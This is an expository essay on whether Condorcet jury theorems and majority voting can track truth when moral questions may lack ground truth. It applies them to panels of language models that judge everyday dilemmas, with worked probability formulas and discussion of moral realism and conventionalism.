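# Whether majority verdicts can be truth-tracking when moral questions lack ground truth

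## What jury theorems promise and what they assume

A jury theorem is a mathematical result about how often a group decides correctly, given how often its members do. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the first in 1785. He considered people choosing between two options, one of them correct. If each person is more likely to be right than wrong, and their mistakes are unconnected, the majority is more likely to be right than any one person alone. Political theorists have used this result to defend democracy, and developers of AI systems now use it to justify asking several language models the same question and taking the majority answer. Both uses are harder to justify for moral questions, because the theorem concerns the chance of a *correct* verdict, and philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have correct answers and, if they do, what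 makes them correct.

A family dispute illustrates the difficulty. In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had language models judge everyday dilemmas from Reddit. In one, the narrator had bought his nephews an Xbox. They became addicted to it, neglected school and ignored their mother's warnings. When she destroyed the accessories, they hid the console. After more warnings, the uncle traded the Xbox for furniture from a restaurant that was closing down, and his nephews have hated him ever since. Four models (Moonshot, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Claude) judged the trade, and the method pooled their verdicts, giving more weight to the models it rated as reliable. The pooled verdict was "immoral" by the standards of both duties and rules (deontology) and total benefit (utilitarianism). Ten annotators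 from Asia and ten from Europe also judged the trade, and both groups found it acceptable by both standards.

Twenty people outnumber four models, but the headcount settles who is right only if the correct verdict is whichever one most people hold, which is itself a contested moral theory. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), a comparison of human and model judgments, expressly declines to treat human majorities as moral ground truth. Yuan and colleagues start from the premise that social dilemmas "rarely admit objectively correct judgments", so they score each model by its fit with the pooled consensus. If they are right about the Xbox dilemma, the models and the annotators can differ without anyone being mistaken, but if they are wrong, someone has made a mistake. Condorcet's theorem cannot decide between these possibilities, because it assumes that a correct answer exists.

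The four models form what this report calls a model jury, meaning several language models, or several versions of one, that judge the same case separately. Some rule, usually majority vote, then combines their verdicts into one. *SLMJury* (2026) uses one of the simplest designs. Three small models each label a case, and the panel adopts any label that at least two of them choose. Otherwise the outcome is "undefined". A single model can also form a jury by answering the same question many times, which is called self-consistency. Anyone can assemble a model jury in seconds and enlarge it at will, so the theorem's promise about larger juries matters in practice, as it seldom does for human juries.

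### The theorem and its reverse

Suppose an odd number *n* of jurors, each of whom votes for the correct option with probability *p*, independently of the rest. The majority is right whenever at least (*n* + 1)/2 of them are right, so the probability of a correct majority is

$$P_{\text{maj}}(n,p)=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Each term is the probability of exactly *k* correct votes, which is the number of ways to pick the *k* jurors who are right multiplied by the probability of any one such pattern. For nine jurors with *p* = 0.6, the terms for five to nine correct votes are about 0.251, 0.251, 0.161, 0.060 and 0.010, which add up to 0.733. So if each of the nine jurors is right six times in ten, the majority is right nearly three times in four.

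Now let *p* be 0.4. The same sum gives 0.267, and the panel is worse than any of its members.

The reason is easiest to see by adding two jurors to the nine and asking when they change the verdict. They turn a wrong verdict into a right one only if exactly four of the nine were right and both newcomers are right. They turn a right verdict into a wrong one only if exactly five were right and both newcomers are wrong. Writing *q* for 1 − *p*, the first event has probability 126*p*⁶*q*⁵ and the second 126*p*⁵*q*⁶, so the net gain from the extra pair is

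$$126\,p^{5}q^{5}\,(p-q).$$

Everything in front of the bracket is positive, so the sign depends only on *p* − *q*, which is positive when a juror is more often right than wrong. At *p* = 0.6 the gain is 0.020, and at 0.4 the loss is the same size. A similar expression holds for every odd jury, so each enlargement makes a correct majority more likely if *p* is above one half and less likely if it is below. As the jury grows without limit, the law of large numbers implies that the share of correct votes settles near *p*, so the majority is correct in the first case and incorrect in the second.

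*Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin 2001) gives the chance of a correct majority for juries of many sizes. The figures below for competence 0.51 and 0.6 with eleven or more jurors come from that paper, and the others are calculated from the formula.

| Jurors | Competence 0.4 | Competence 0.51 | Competence 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.267 | 0.525 | 0.733 |
| 11 | 0.247 | 0.527 | 0.753 |
| 51 | 0.074 | 0.557 | 0.926 |
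| 101 | 0.021 | 0.580 | 0.979 |

The theorem requires jurors to be only slightly better than a coin, as its defenders often remark, but with such jurors the majority's accuracy rises slowly as the group grows. The middle column shows this. In List and Goodin's calculations, when each voter has a 0.51 chance of being right, it takes 1,001 voters for the majority to reach 0.737, about the same as nine voters at 0.6.

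A lopsided vote is good evidence that voters lean toward one answer, but no evidence about whether that answer is correct. Goodin and Estlund, in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, point out that if 60 percent of a large electorate back a proposal, the theorem's logic implies that voters' average competence, their probability of choosing correctly, is either 0.6 or 0.4, since both values would produce that split equally well.

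A panel can be reliable even if its votes are often divided. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often the user of a panel of AI advisers should expect at least two votes on each side. With twenty independent advisers, each right nine times in ten, the majority is almost certain to be correct, yet the user sees such a split about 61 percent of the time.

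### Competence, independence and sincerity

The theorem's guarantee is conditional on three things about the jurors, and each of them contains a reference to the correct answer.

*Jury Theorems*, a 2020 handbook chapter by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, makes the reference to a correct answer explicit. It assigns each juror *i* an event *R*ᵢ, the event that *i* votes correctly, and defines this as a match between the juror's vote and the "state". In the simplest version, the state is the correct option. Competence is the condition that the probability of *R*ᵢ exceeds one half, and independence is the condition that the events *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on are probabilistically independent. Without a state, *R*ᵢ is undefined, so neither premise is true or false.

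A juror can be right more than half the time, as the competence premise requires, without tracking the truth. If the act was wrong in 70 percent of a set of cases, a model that answers "immoral" every time scores 0.7 without using any information about the individual cases. Philosophers reserve the term truth-tracking for giving the correct answer because it is correct, so that a different truth would have produced a different verdict. The constant model fails this test because its verdict never changes. A stricter version of the premise requires a juror to be right more often than not both among the cases where the act was wrong and among those where it was acceptable. This excludes the constant model, which scores zero on the acceptable cases.

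Bigger juries are always better only if the jurors are also about equally competent. If a juror who is right nine times in ten joins two who are right six times in ten, their majority is right only 79 percent of the time, so the best juror would do better alone. This matters for panels that mix strong and weak models.

Independence is the premise that people most often misread. Jurors who never speak to one another can still make the same mistakes because the same things influenced them. In the Xbox case, the four models judged separately, but they all read the same short summary instead of the uncle's own post. GPT-4o mini, one of the four judges, had written that summary. If it left out something that excused the uncle or counted against him, it misled all four judges. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence than four independent verdicts.

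When questions have known answers, it is sometimes possible to measure how much correlated errors reduce the benefit of majority voting. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three classifiers built on the same underlying model sorted the speakers in recordings of city council meetings. They were right 84.7, 86.7 and 85.2 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, their majority would have been right about 94 percent of the time by Condorcet's calculation, but it was right 87.7 percent of the time. The paper describes this as consistent with the theorem under weak correlation, which seems generous, because the vote gained one point over the best single classifier and independent voters would have gained between seven and eight. As its title indicates, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) also finds that correlated errors reduce the effective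 size of a panel of models.

The standard repair to the independence assumption is to require that jurors' votes be independent *given* the truth. Jurors may then all find guilt easier to spot than innocence, but shared evidence, concepts and distractions can still lead them to the same mistakes. Requiring independence given all common influences addresses this but makes the competence assumption implausible, because some of those influences are misleading and jurors faced with misleading evidence are usually wrong. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's example, an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer on the security footage, so good jurors convict.

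They conclude that the two premises are almost never justified together, and they replace the competence premise with a weaker one. Jurors need only *tend* to competence, meaning that cases in which they do better than chance by some margin must be at least as common as cases in which they do worse by that margin. Larger juries are then still more reliable, but their reliability no longer approaches certainty. If the shared circumstances favour the truth in four cases out of five and mislead in the fifth, no number of jurors will push the majority's reliability above 0.8. This is the more relevant theorem for model juries, because hardly any real panel meets the assumptions under which reliability approaches certainty.

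Sincerity, finally, is the condition that jurors vote for the option they believe to be correct. It is needed because competence belongs first to jurors' beliefs, while majority rule counts only their votes. Jurors can vote insincerely without any bad motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a juror on a panel of nine who believes the defendant guilty. Her vote matters only if the other eight are split four to four, in which case four competent colleagues believe the defendant innocent, and that is reason enough to doubt her own view. So she votes to acquit. If all nine reason this way, they unanimously acquit a defendant they all think guilty.

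Language models judging separately have no obvious reason to vote strategically, but their votes can still be insincere if the instructions ask for something other than their own verdict. Yuan and colleagues asked the human annotators whether they thought the uncle's behaviour was morally acceptable. The prompt for the models told them that they represented "a wide range of people's thoughts" and asked them to estimate how likely the public was to see the behaviour as moral or immoral. A model could follow that instruction perfectly without having any view on whether the uncle did wrong. It is therefore unclear whether the models and the annotators were answering the same question, and a verdict can be correct or incorrect only as an answer to a particular question.

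### A standard that does not depend on the vote

All three conditions presuppose that one option is correct. They also presuppose that it is correct before the vote and independently of it, which is easier to overlook. This requires a process-independent standard of correctness, which holds whoever votes and however the votes are combined.

Suppose we drop this requirement and define the correct verdict on the Xbox as whatever the majority of the panel says. Then every panel is always right, whatever its size or membership, and a juror's competence is the rate at which they side with the majority. If nine jurors each toss a fair coin, any one of them lands on the majority side about 64 percent of the time, because a juror's own vote helps to make the majority. By this definition all nine are competent, which is absurd. This happens because the standard no longer measures anything outside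 the vote.

List and Goodin distinguish epistemic democrats, who hold that there is a procedure-independent fact about which outcome is best and that the point of voting is to find it, from procedural democrats, who hold that there is no such fact and that an outcome is right because the right procedure produced it. Fabienne Peter, in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, uses "standard account" for any epistemic theory of democracy on which voting tracks a procedure-independent truth. List and Goodin observe that with only two options, both camps recommend majority rule. In such cases, nobody can tell from a panel's use of majority voting whether its designers think they are detecting an answer or making a decision.

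In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that a process-independent standard for moral questions does not require moral facts that are valid for everyone and independent of what anyone thinks. The theorems require only that the facts about correctness do not depend on the group's choice, its deliberations or the way it adds up the votes. Facts that people have created can meet this condition. If a society has come to share a moral norm over time, a jury can be right or wrong about that norm, as long as the norm was established before the vote and not by it.

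This seems correct as a point about the theorem's logic, and it considerably widens the range of moral views under which a model jury could be reliable. But anyone who uses it needs a norm, settled in advance, that covers the case, and has to say whose norm it is. The Asian and European annotators happened to agree about the Xbox. In another case from the same study, a man declined to continue keeping his former fiancée's cat when her job abroad was extended. The Asian group judged this immoral by both standards, and the European group judged it acceptable by both. If each group reflected a norm where its members live, "the correct verdict on the cat" has no meaning until someone specifies a community.

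The possible sources of the standard therefore depend on one's view of morality. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes. For a realist, the uncle's trade may have been wrong even if everybody approved of it, and the question is whether jurors can detect this. Moral anti-realism covers the views that deny realism, which have little else in common.

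Some anti-realists hold that moral truth exists but depends on people. According to conventionalism, an act is right if the values prevailing in a community recommend it, so the uncle's case depends on what his community thinks about gifts, discipline and children's property. According to majoritarianism, the correct collective choice is the one that is correct from the standpoint of most of the community. That majority has a view whether or not a jury ever sits. A model jury would be trying to identify that view, and could get it wrong.

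Other anti-realists don't posit moral facts. Expressivists hold that moral claims express attitudes or plans rather than describe facts, so calling the trade immoral is, roughly, disapproving of it or planning not to act that way. Error theorists hold that moral claims are attempts to state facts, and that they are all false because there are no moral facts. For an error theorist, the models' verdict on the uncle is false, and so is the claim that he had a moral duty to get rid of the console.

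### Two ways to lack ground truth

Researchers who work with model juries often say that moral questions have no ground truth. This can mean either that there is no fact of the matter or that there is a fact but no accepted answer key for scoring the judges.

Yuan and colleagues mean that there is no fact to find when they write that people facing such dilemmas seek "reference, not truth". *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), by contrast, is about missing labels. It compares using language models to judge other models' moral sensitivity without labels to having students mark each other's homework, a comparison that only works if the homework has right answers. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, say that ground-truth data for moral evaluation are difficult to construct because ethical frameworks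 are plural and biases pervasive. Bias makes the answer harder to find. Plural frameworks could do the same, or they could mean that there are several answers and no fact about which is best.

Many ordinary questions have true answers that people cannot look up when they need them. Sasahara and colleagues analyse only questions with a ground truth, such as medical screening, but their user does not know that truth when asking for advice and sees only the advisers' votes. In screening, the truth usually becomes known later, when the patient develops the disease or does not, but in moral and political matters it may never become known. Williams (2025), in *Does this democracy work?*, compares this problem to one faced by early chemists, who had to know that a thermometer was accurate before they could trust its reading of the water, but had to know the water's temperature before they could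 check the thermometer. Similarly, to trust a vote about justice, one must know that the voters are reliable, and to check this, one must already know which of their decisions were just.

If there is a fact about the uncle but no answer key, the theorem applies to a nine-model jury of the kind described above. If the jury's members are independent and each has competence 0.6 on cases like this one, the majority has a 0.73 chance of being right. If their competence is 0.4, the chance is 0.27. One of these figures may well be true even though nobody can say which. If there is no fact, neither figure is true of the jury, and a better key would not help because there would be no correct answer to put in it.

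An answer key can also exist without a moral fact behind it. Anyone can collect labels for moral cases and score models against them, and the scores will be definite numbers. If the twenty annotators' answer is the key for the Xbox case, the four models failed that item. Whether the models also misjudged the uncle depends on whether the annotators' answer was correct or only their opinion.

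## The realist reading: votes as evidence about moral truth

To a moral realist, whether the uncle wronged his nephews is a question of fact, like whether a patient has a disease. Nobody can look up the answer, but each juror's vote is a fallible test for it. *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List, 2004) applies the same mathematics to twelve jurors voting on a defendant's guilt and to twelve runs of a medical test on one patient. If that mathematics also applies to moral questions, a model jury's majority verdict estimates a fact, and people can ask how far to trust the estimate.

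An ordinary notion of truth is enough for the realist. *Democratic Authority* (Estlund 2007) uses "moral truth" to mean only that if gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that gender discrimination is unjust. Few people believe that nothing is just or unjust, so few can object to truth in this sense. Realists add that the injustice does not depend on anyone's opinion, which supplies the process-independent standard that the theorem requires.

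### The case for pooling moral judgments

Realists also need an account of how people discover moral facts, and many appeal to ordinary reasoning. People compare cases, notice that a principle they accept would condemn something they approve of, and give up one or the other. They make mistakes for many reasons. A juror who hates video games will lean towards the uncle, and one who once had a present taken away will lean against him. When mistakes have unrelated causes, they push jurors in different directions and tend to cancel in a large vote. Whatever grasp of the truth the jurors have pushes them all the same way, so it remains in the total.

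The grasp of moral truth that the theorem requires can be weak. In *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy* (2018), Goodin and Spiekermann argue that real democracies often meet the theorem's conditions. A voter with no information and no leanings votes at random and is right half the time. Most voters have picked up some relevant information, if only by accident, which should make them right slightly more often than that. Goodin and Spiekermann find it hard to see how people in general could do worse than chance. If 600 legislators each have a 0.55 chance of being right, their majority is right more than 99 times in 100. *Voting in Search of the Public Good* defends the idea that some ballots serve to identify the policy that best promotes the public good, and its argument also needs average competence to be only slightly better than chance.

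Goodin and Spiekermann weaken the requirement further by counting the best option on the agenda as the correct one. Jurors who choose between trading the Xbox and keeping it do not have to know what an ideal uncle would have done. This makes the theorem easier to apply, but the verdict is then evidence only about which of the available options is best. If the uncle should have handed the console to the boys' mother, a panel that considers only trading or keeping it can be perfectly reliable and never find this out.

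The argument also holds for more than two options. List and Goodin proved a version for plurality voting, where the option with the most votes wins. Each juror only has to be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one, so jurors can be wrong more often than right. If each juror chooses the correct option with probability 0.4 and two wrong ones with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25, the correct option comes first 41 percent of the time with 11 jurors, 61 percent with 51 and 97 percent with 1,001. A realist could therefore let a panel answer "wrong", "acceptable" or "wrong but excusable", though a panel of ordinary size would gain little from voting if its members were this unreliable.

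### What a vote margin is worth

The jury theorem gives the probability, before anyone votes, that the majority will be right. Someone reading a panel's verdict wants to know how likely that verdict is to be right given how the panel split. List derives this probability from Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence.

Suppose *h* jurors vote "immoral" and *k* vote "acceptable", and each is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If the act was immoral, *h* jurors are right and *k* are wrong, and the chance of that pattern of votes is *p*ʰ(1 − *p*)ᵏ. If the act was acceptable, the roles switch and the chance is *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ʰ. Dividing one by the other shows how strongly the votes favour "immoral", and multiplying by the prior odds, the odds one gave before seeing the votes, gives the new odds. With *r* as the prior probability that the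 act was immoral,

$$\frac{P(\text{immoral}\mid\text{votes})}{P(\text{acceptable}\mid\text{votes})}=\frac{r}{1-r}\times\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{h-k}.$$

At *p* = 0.6, each vote in the margin multiplies the odds by 1.5. The table applies the formula to every possible majority for "immoral" on a panel of nine.

| Vote | Competence 0.6, prior 0.5 | Competence 0.6, prior 0.2 | Competence 0.4, prior 0.5 |
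|---|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| 6–3 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 7–2 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| 8–1 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.06 |
| 9–0 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.03 |

Over many cases such a panel is right 73 percent of the time, but that average includes some verdicts that are close to a coin toss and others that are almost certainly right. A 5–4 verdict is exactly as strong as evidence as one juror's opinion, because the other eight votes cancel out.

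The prior makes a large difference, and it is hard to set for moral questions. In a criminal trial, it could be the share of the population guilty of such a charge. The uncle's case has no population to count, so the prior is whatever the reader thought of the trade before consulting the panel. Two readers who trust the jurors equally but start from different priors can end up 88 percent and 65 percent sure that he did wrong after seeing the same 7–2 vote.

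The formula depends on the vote only through the margin *h* − *k*. A jury that splits 507 to 493 has a margin of 14 and a unanimous jury of twelve has a margin of 12, so by the formula the narrow majority is more trustworthy. This is correct if *p* is known, but a thousand jurors with competence 0.6 would almost never split so evenly, so that vote would be a reason to doubt the figure. Romeijn and Atkinson, in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, let the vote change the estimate of the jurors' competence as well as of the fact, and find that the size of the jury then matters too. If the two answers are equally likely beforehand, and so is every competence between one half and one, a 9–0 vote makes the verdict about 99.9 percent likely to be right, while a 55–46 vote, with the same margin, makes it about 81 percent likely.

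Moral panels could easily violate another of the formula's assumptions, that jurors recognise immoral acts and acceptable acts equally well. List shows that without it the margin alone no longer determines how likely the majority is to be right. Jurors who condemn too readily might call 90 percent of immoral acts "immoral" but only 60 percent of acceptable acts "acceptable". They do better than chance on both kinds of act, yet with an even prior, a 5–4 vote for "immoral" leaves only a 4 percent chance that the act was immoral. Because these jurors seldom excuse an immoral act, each vote for "acceptable" multiplies the odds that the act was acceptable by six, while each vote for "immoral" multiplies the odds that it was immoral by only 2.25. A 6–3 majority for "immoral" is still probably wrong, and only at 7–2 does the majority become trustworthy, with a probability of 0.89, so simple majority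 is the wrong rule for interpreting this panel's votes.

A verdict is also weaker evidence if the jurors might do worse than chance. If someone thinks it 80 percent likely that a panel's competence on moral cases is 0.6 and 20 percent likely that it is 0.4, a 9–0 vote should make them only 78 percent confident in the verdict. Larger unanimous panels bring the figure closer to 80 percent but never above it, because under these assumptions a verdict can be no more credible than the claim that its jurors do better than chance.

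### Should a dissenter give way?

If the formula holds, a person who disagrees with a competent panel should move towards its verdict. Pettit (2006), in *When to Defer to Majority Testimony — and When Not*, describes a case where this seems right. You remember a car driving through a red light, but most of the other witnesses, who were just as well placed, say the light was green. You should probably conclude that you saw it wrong. Now suppose there is a fact about whether abortion is wrong, you believe it is, and most of the people you consider as intelligent, informed and impartial as yourself disagree. Pettit thinks you should not change your mind just because they are the majority, even though the jury theorem may apply equally well to this case.

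His reason is that a belief about abortion supports and depends on many others, while a belief about a traffic light is connected to little else. This does not rest on doubts about moral truth. If you copy the majority on abortion alone, your beliefs no longer fit together. If you copy it on every question, you may contradict yourself, because majority views can be inconsistent even when each voter's views are consistent.

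Three jurors in the Xbox case could produce such a contradiction. Anna thinks the boys had fair warning, but that nobody may take back a gift. Ben thinks they had fair warning and that fair warning entitles a giver to take a gift back, so he concludes that the uncle was entitled to the console. Carla accepts Ben's principle but thinks the warning was not fair. The panel therefore finds, by two to one each time, that the boys had fair warning, that fair warning entitles a giver to take a gift back, and that the uncle was not entitled to the console. Pettit shows that deferring only to large enough supermajorities avoids the problem. For three claims connected like these, 70 percent is large enough.

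Pettit considers only people who must either believe a claim or reject it. A realist can instead treat verdicts as estimates, which is a good reply for small panels. At competence 0.6 and even priors, each two-to-one vote makes its claim 60 percent likely, and three claims can each be 60 percent likely even if they cannot all be true. The reply fails for large panels. If 999 jurors divide equally among Anna's, Ben's and Carla's positions, each of the three claims wins by 666 to 333, and the formula makes all three practically certain. At least one claim is false, so two thirds of the jurors were wrong about it, and it was a mistake to assume they had competence 0.6 on all three.

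Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, does not see inconsistent majorities as a problem. A patient who consults a panel of doctors wants the best treatment and need not care whether the majority's answers form a coherent view, provided there is independent reason to think that majority voting is the best way to choose the treatment. That condition is hard for moral panels to meet, and large majorities that contradict each other are evidence that they don't meet it.

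### Worse than a coin

Estlund says a person could "easily" be dumber than a coin flip. Goodin and Spiekermann's argument starts from a voter with no information and adds knowledge, which can only help. But people also acquire convictions, and a false conviction does more damage than ignorance. Estlund argues that voters in a systematically racist or sexist society could well do worse than a coin on political questions that involve race or sex. Their errors would not cancel, because they would all point the same way.

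Goodin and Spiekermann accept that prejudice reduces competence, but hope that a wide franchise dilutes it by bringing in voters with different outlooks. This works when the voters' prejudices run in opposite directions, which depends on the question and on who votes. In a jury of models, developers choose the members, so there is no wide franchise.

Estlund also doubts that a tiny advantage over chance does much good, and the formula supports this doubt for panels of the usual size. If nine jurors with competence 0.51 vote unanimously, the probability that they are right is only 0.59, slightly lower than for one juror with competence 0.6.

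A realist can argue that a language model might do better than that on moral questions because it may avoid the two most common sources of human error, ignorance and partiality. Developers train models on a large share of what people have written, including moral philosophy, advice columns and arguments about particular cases, so the training data probably includes objections that most human jurors have never heard. A model also has no personal stake, such as relatives to favor, taxes to pay or an election to win. If moral knowledge comes from comparing many cases and testing principles against them, a system that can quickly recall thousands of cases and principles seems well placed to have some.

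Both points are open to doubt. The texts that contain the arguments also contain prejudices, and a model can learn both. Developers then train models further on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards verdicts that the raters approve of. On a realist view, biased raters can approve of false verdicts. Having no stake removes distortion from self-interest, but not the prejudices a model learned from the text. A model could also know every argument about abortion and still misjudge which is strongest.

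A model's consistency makes Estlund's worry more serious. In a prejudiced human population, the strength of the prejudice varies, and some people don't share it. A single model has much the same dispositions in every case. If it misjudges one type of case, such as disputes between parents and children, it may misjudge nearly all cases of that type, and asking it a hundred times will then produce a large majority for the wrong answer.

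The claim that models do better than chance on moral questions is too general to assess. A model that condemns torturing animals for fun and approves of keeping harmless promises will score well on a list of cases like these, if realists are right that these judgments are true. But people seldom convene a panel to settle such cases. Goodin and Estlund observe that we put questions to a vote because there is a good case on both sides, so success on easy questions is a poor guide to competence on the ones that reach a panel.

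Goodin and Estlund also suggest treating a landslide as evidence about the voters. In 1964 the US Senate passed the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, which authorised military action in Vietnam, with only two votes against. It is hard to believe that senators have a 98 percent chance of being right about such a matter, or only a 2 percent chance. Goodin and Estlund conclude that the senators were not judging independently and had all relied on the same biased source, President Johnson's fabricated account. A unanimous model jury on a contested moral question raises the same suspicion. Under the formula, unanimity is the best possible evidence, but only because the formula assumes that the jurors share no biased source.

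### Why don't legislatures agree?

The philosopher Christoph Schamberger proposed a different test in 2023. He asked what we would observe if realism were true and voters met the theorem's conditions, rather than measuring voters' moral competence directly. His argument has five steps.

1. If moral facts do not depend on anyone's attitudes, they do not keep changing, and they do not differ from one country to the next.
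2. If legislators are competent, independent and sincere, a large legislature almost always chooses the correct option.
3. Legislatures that face the same question should therefore nearly always give the same answer, and go on giving it.
4. They do not. Some parliaments have legalised same-sex marriage, active euthanasia and certain drugs while others have refused, and policy on markets and welfare swings back and forth with elections.
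5. So if realism is true, legislators fail to meet at least one of the conditions. Schamberger thinks it doubtful that they are, on average, better than chance at finding the moral facts.

He grants that the legislators of some countries may be competent, and that democracies agree on many things, such as the abolition of slavery and freedom of religion. He disputes the general claim that democracies usually get such questions right.

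The argument is valid, and the fourth step is hard to dispute. But the fifth step leaves open which condition has failed, and uniform incompetence would not produce disagreement. If legislators everywhere were right only 40 percent of the time, nearly every large legislature would reach the wrong verdict, and these legislatures would agree as closely as competent ones. Disagreement suggests that legislators in the same country share influences, such as a religious tradition or a national press, that differ from those elsewhere. That would violate independence, and it could happen even if each legislature did better than chance.

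If two legislatures are each right with probability *R* and their errors are independent, they agree with probability *R*² + (1 − *R*)². They agree 98 percent of the time at *R* = 0.99, roughly the reliability the classical theorem predicts for a parliament, but only 58 percent of the time at *R* = 0.7. So even if two democracies disagreed on four questions in ten, each could still be right on seven in ten. Disagreement on that scale refutes the near-certainty of the classical theorem, but it is compatible with the weaker theorem, in which shared circumstances limit a group's reliability. It doesn't show that the legislatures are usually right, though, because legislatures that are right only three times in ten also agree 58 percent of the time.

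Schamberger first considers the reply that democracy is merely more reliable than other systems. Its defenders could support this by pointing out that dictatorships and theocracies differ among themselves even more than democracies do. Schamberger answers that democracies still agree far less than realism and the theorem jointly predict, so the theorem cannot support even the comparative claim. That seems too strong. We would expect moderately reliable bodies to agree moderately, and a modest comparative claim needs no more than that. But the defender must still explain why the agreement comes from tracking the truth.

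Another reply is that convergence takes time. Democracies are young, and same-sex marriage has spread from one to another. When Schamberger wrote, no parliament had repealed its own legalisation. He regards same-sex marriage as a special case, since he finds no similar trend in economic and social policy. He adds that legislatures can converge on mistakes. In the years before he wrote, many Western states had restricted immigration and asylum and become more protectionist, and he doubts that most political philosophers would call this progress. We can count a trend as progress only if we already know which direction is right.

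The reply Schamberger takes most seriously is that moral facts vary with circumstances. Lying is usually wrong but may be right when it saves a life, and a law could likewise be right for one country and wrong for another. A utilitarian might favour state support for churches in a devout country and oppose it in a secular one. Legalising same-sex marriage where most people are hostile to it could provoke a backlash that does more harm than waiting.

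He answers that circumstances explain too little. Utilitarians do not usually recommend opposite laws on abortion or euthanasia for different countries, because the interests of the people directly affected outweigh local differences in preference. He then imagines that the members of the British Parliament and the US Congress swap seats, having lived in the other country long enough to know it well and intending to stay. He expects the British members to raise American spending on health care and shorten prison sentences, and the Americans to push British policy the other way. Each country's circumstances would be unchanged, so the change in policy must come from the legislators. This is a conjecture, but a plausible one. Schamberger concedes that a realist could make moral facts so sensitive to local conditions that opposite policies are both right. But that realist could no longer claim,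 as Goodin and Spiekermann do, that the theorem works with a broad range of views about morality.

A related reply holds that public acceptance is itself a moral reason for a law, so different laws can be right where people accept different things. Schamberger agrees that acceptance may count for something, but he holds that other reasons can outweigh it and that no amount of acceptance makes an unjust law just. Acceptance could explain small differences between countries' laws, but if one state permits active euthanasia and another punishes it, he thinks one of them has a bad law.

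### The same test for model juries

Researchers can actually run the seat-swapping experiment with models by giving two panels exactly the same description of a case, including the same facts about who accepts what. If the panels then disagree, differences in circumstances or public acceptance cannot explain it, so a realist has to conclude that at least one panel is wrong. Schamberger's argument would therefore be more decisive against model juries than against parliaments, if model juries disagreed as much.

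Panels of models may agree on contested moral questions far more than legislatures do, in which case the fourth step of the argument would be false for them. The argument would then fail to refute the realist, but the agreement would not support realism either, because panels whose members share a mistake also agree. Even if two panels made their errors independently, agreement in 98 percent of cases would be equally consistent with each panel being right 99 percent of the time and with each being right 1 percent of the time. Model panels also often have members in common, or members trained on much the same text, so one would expect them to agree whether or not any of them had detected a moral fact.

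Disagreement can also reappear when one compares the models with other judges, as in the Xbox case, or those judges with one another, as in the case of the former fiancée's cat. For a realist, at least one of the two groups of annotators is mistaken about the cat, and neither can defend its verdict by appealing to local circumstances, because the man's circumstances were part of the case. Two cases judged by groups of ten are not enough to estimate anyone's competence, but they show that the result of a convergence test depends on whose verdicts one includes. A panel's designer can remove disagreement by leaving out the judges who would have dissented.

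The last reply Schamberger discusses is that politicians want re-election, so they vote for what their electorate wants rather than what they believe is right. He responds that such politicians are either voting insincerely or using a different standard of correctness, the values or majority opinion of their own country. Models don't seek re-election, but a prompt can have a similar effect. Yuan and colleagues told their models to estimate how the public would judge each case. A panel that follows this instruction is estimating public opinion rather than the fact a realist has in mind, however well it performs. Its estimate can still be right or wrong, and on some views of morality, what a community thinks determines whether a moral verdict is correct. Schamberger doubts that legislators fit the theorem any better on those views.

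## Truths that people make: conventions, majorities and one truth per voter

Some communities hold that a gift belongs to whoever received it, whatever that person does with it afterwards. If the uncle lives in one of them, a conventionalist concludes that he did wrong. Several theories make moral truth depend on people in this way and still leave a jury something to discover. They differ on whose attitudes count, and under what circumstances.

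### What a community holds

For Goodin and Spiekermann, the norms in force "around here" depend on what members of a community generally regard with a critical, reflective attitude of a moral kind. A habit alone is not a norm. Most families in a town may eat at seven, but nobody reproaches a family that eats at nine. If the community has a norm against reclaiming gifts, people reproach an uncle who takes one back, and if he shares the norm, he accepts that he deserves the reproach.

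A model jury that judges the Xbox case by this standard has to estimate which norms about gifts, warnings and children the community holds, and then what those norms imply for this uncle. A researcher checking the jury would do better to ask members when they would reproach someone for taking back a gift, what excuses they would accept and whether the same rule covers a bicycle, and then work out what follows for the console. Simply asking whether the uncle did wrong could mislead, because members' verdicts can conflict with their own norms. A community can firmly believe that gifts are final and still approve of this trade because most of its members despise video games.

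Under conventionalism, a moral verdict can be correct only if the community has a fairly broad consensus. If half the community thinks relatives may take back a misused gift and half thinks gifts are final, no norm covers the case, and neither "immoral" nor "acceptable" is correct. A panel that must choose between two labels will produce a majority anyway, so a panel that estimates conventions needs a third label for such cases. Its designers must also specify which community's norms count, since the uncle's family, town and country may hold different ones.

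Majoritarianism suits divided communities better. Goodin and Spiekermann accept that different answers are correct from different standpoints, and favour the majority's answer when the community has to adopt one for everybody. They add that constraints must keep the majority from becoming tyrannical. A jury applying this standard must therefore sometimes judge whether a constraint rules out the majority's answer. Constraints fixed by the majority's own values would not constrain it, so majoritarianism has to take them from some other moral theory.

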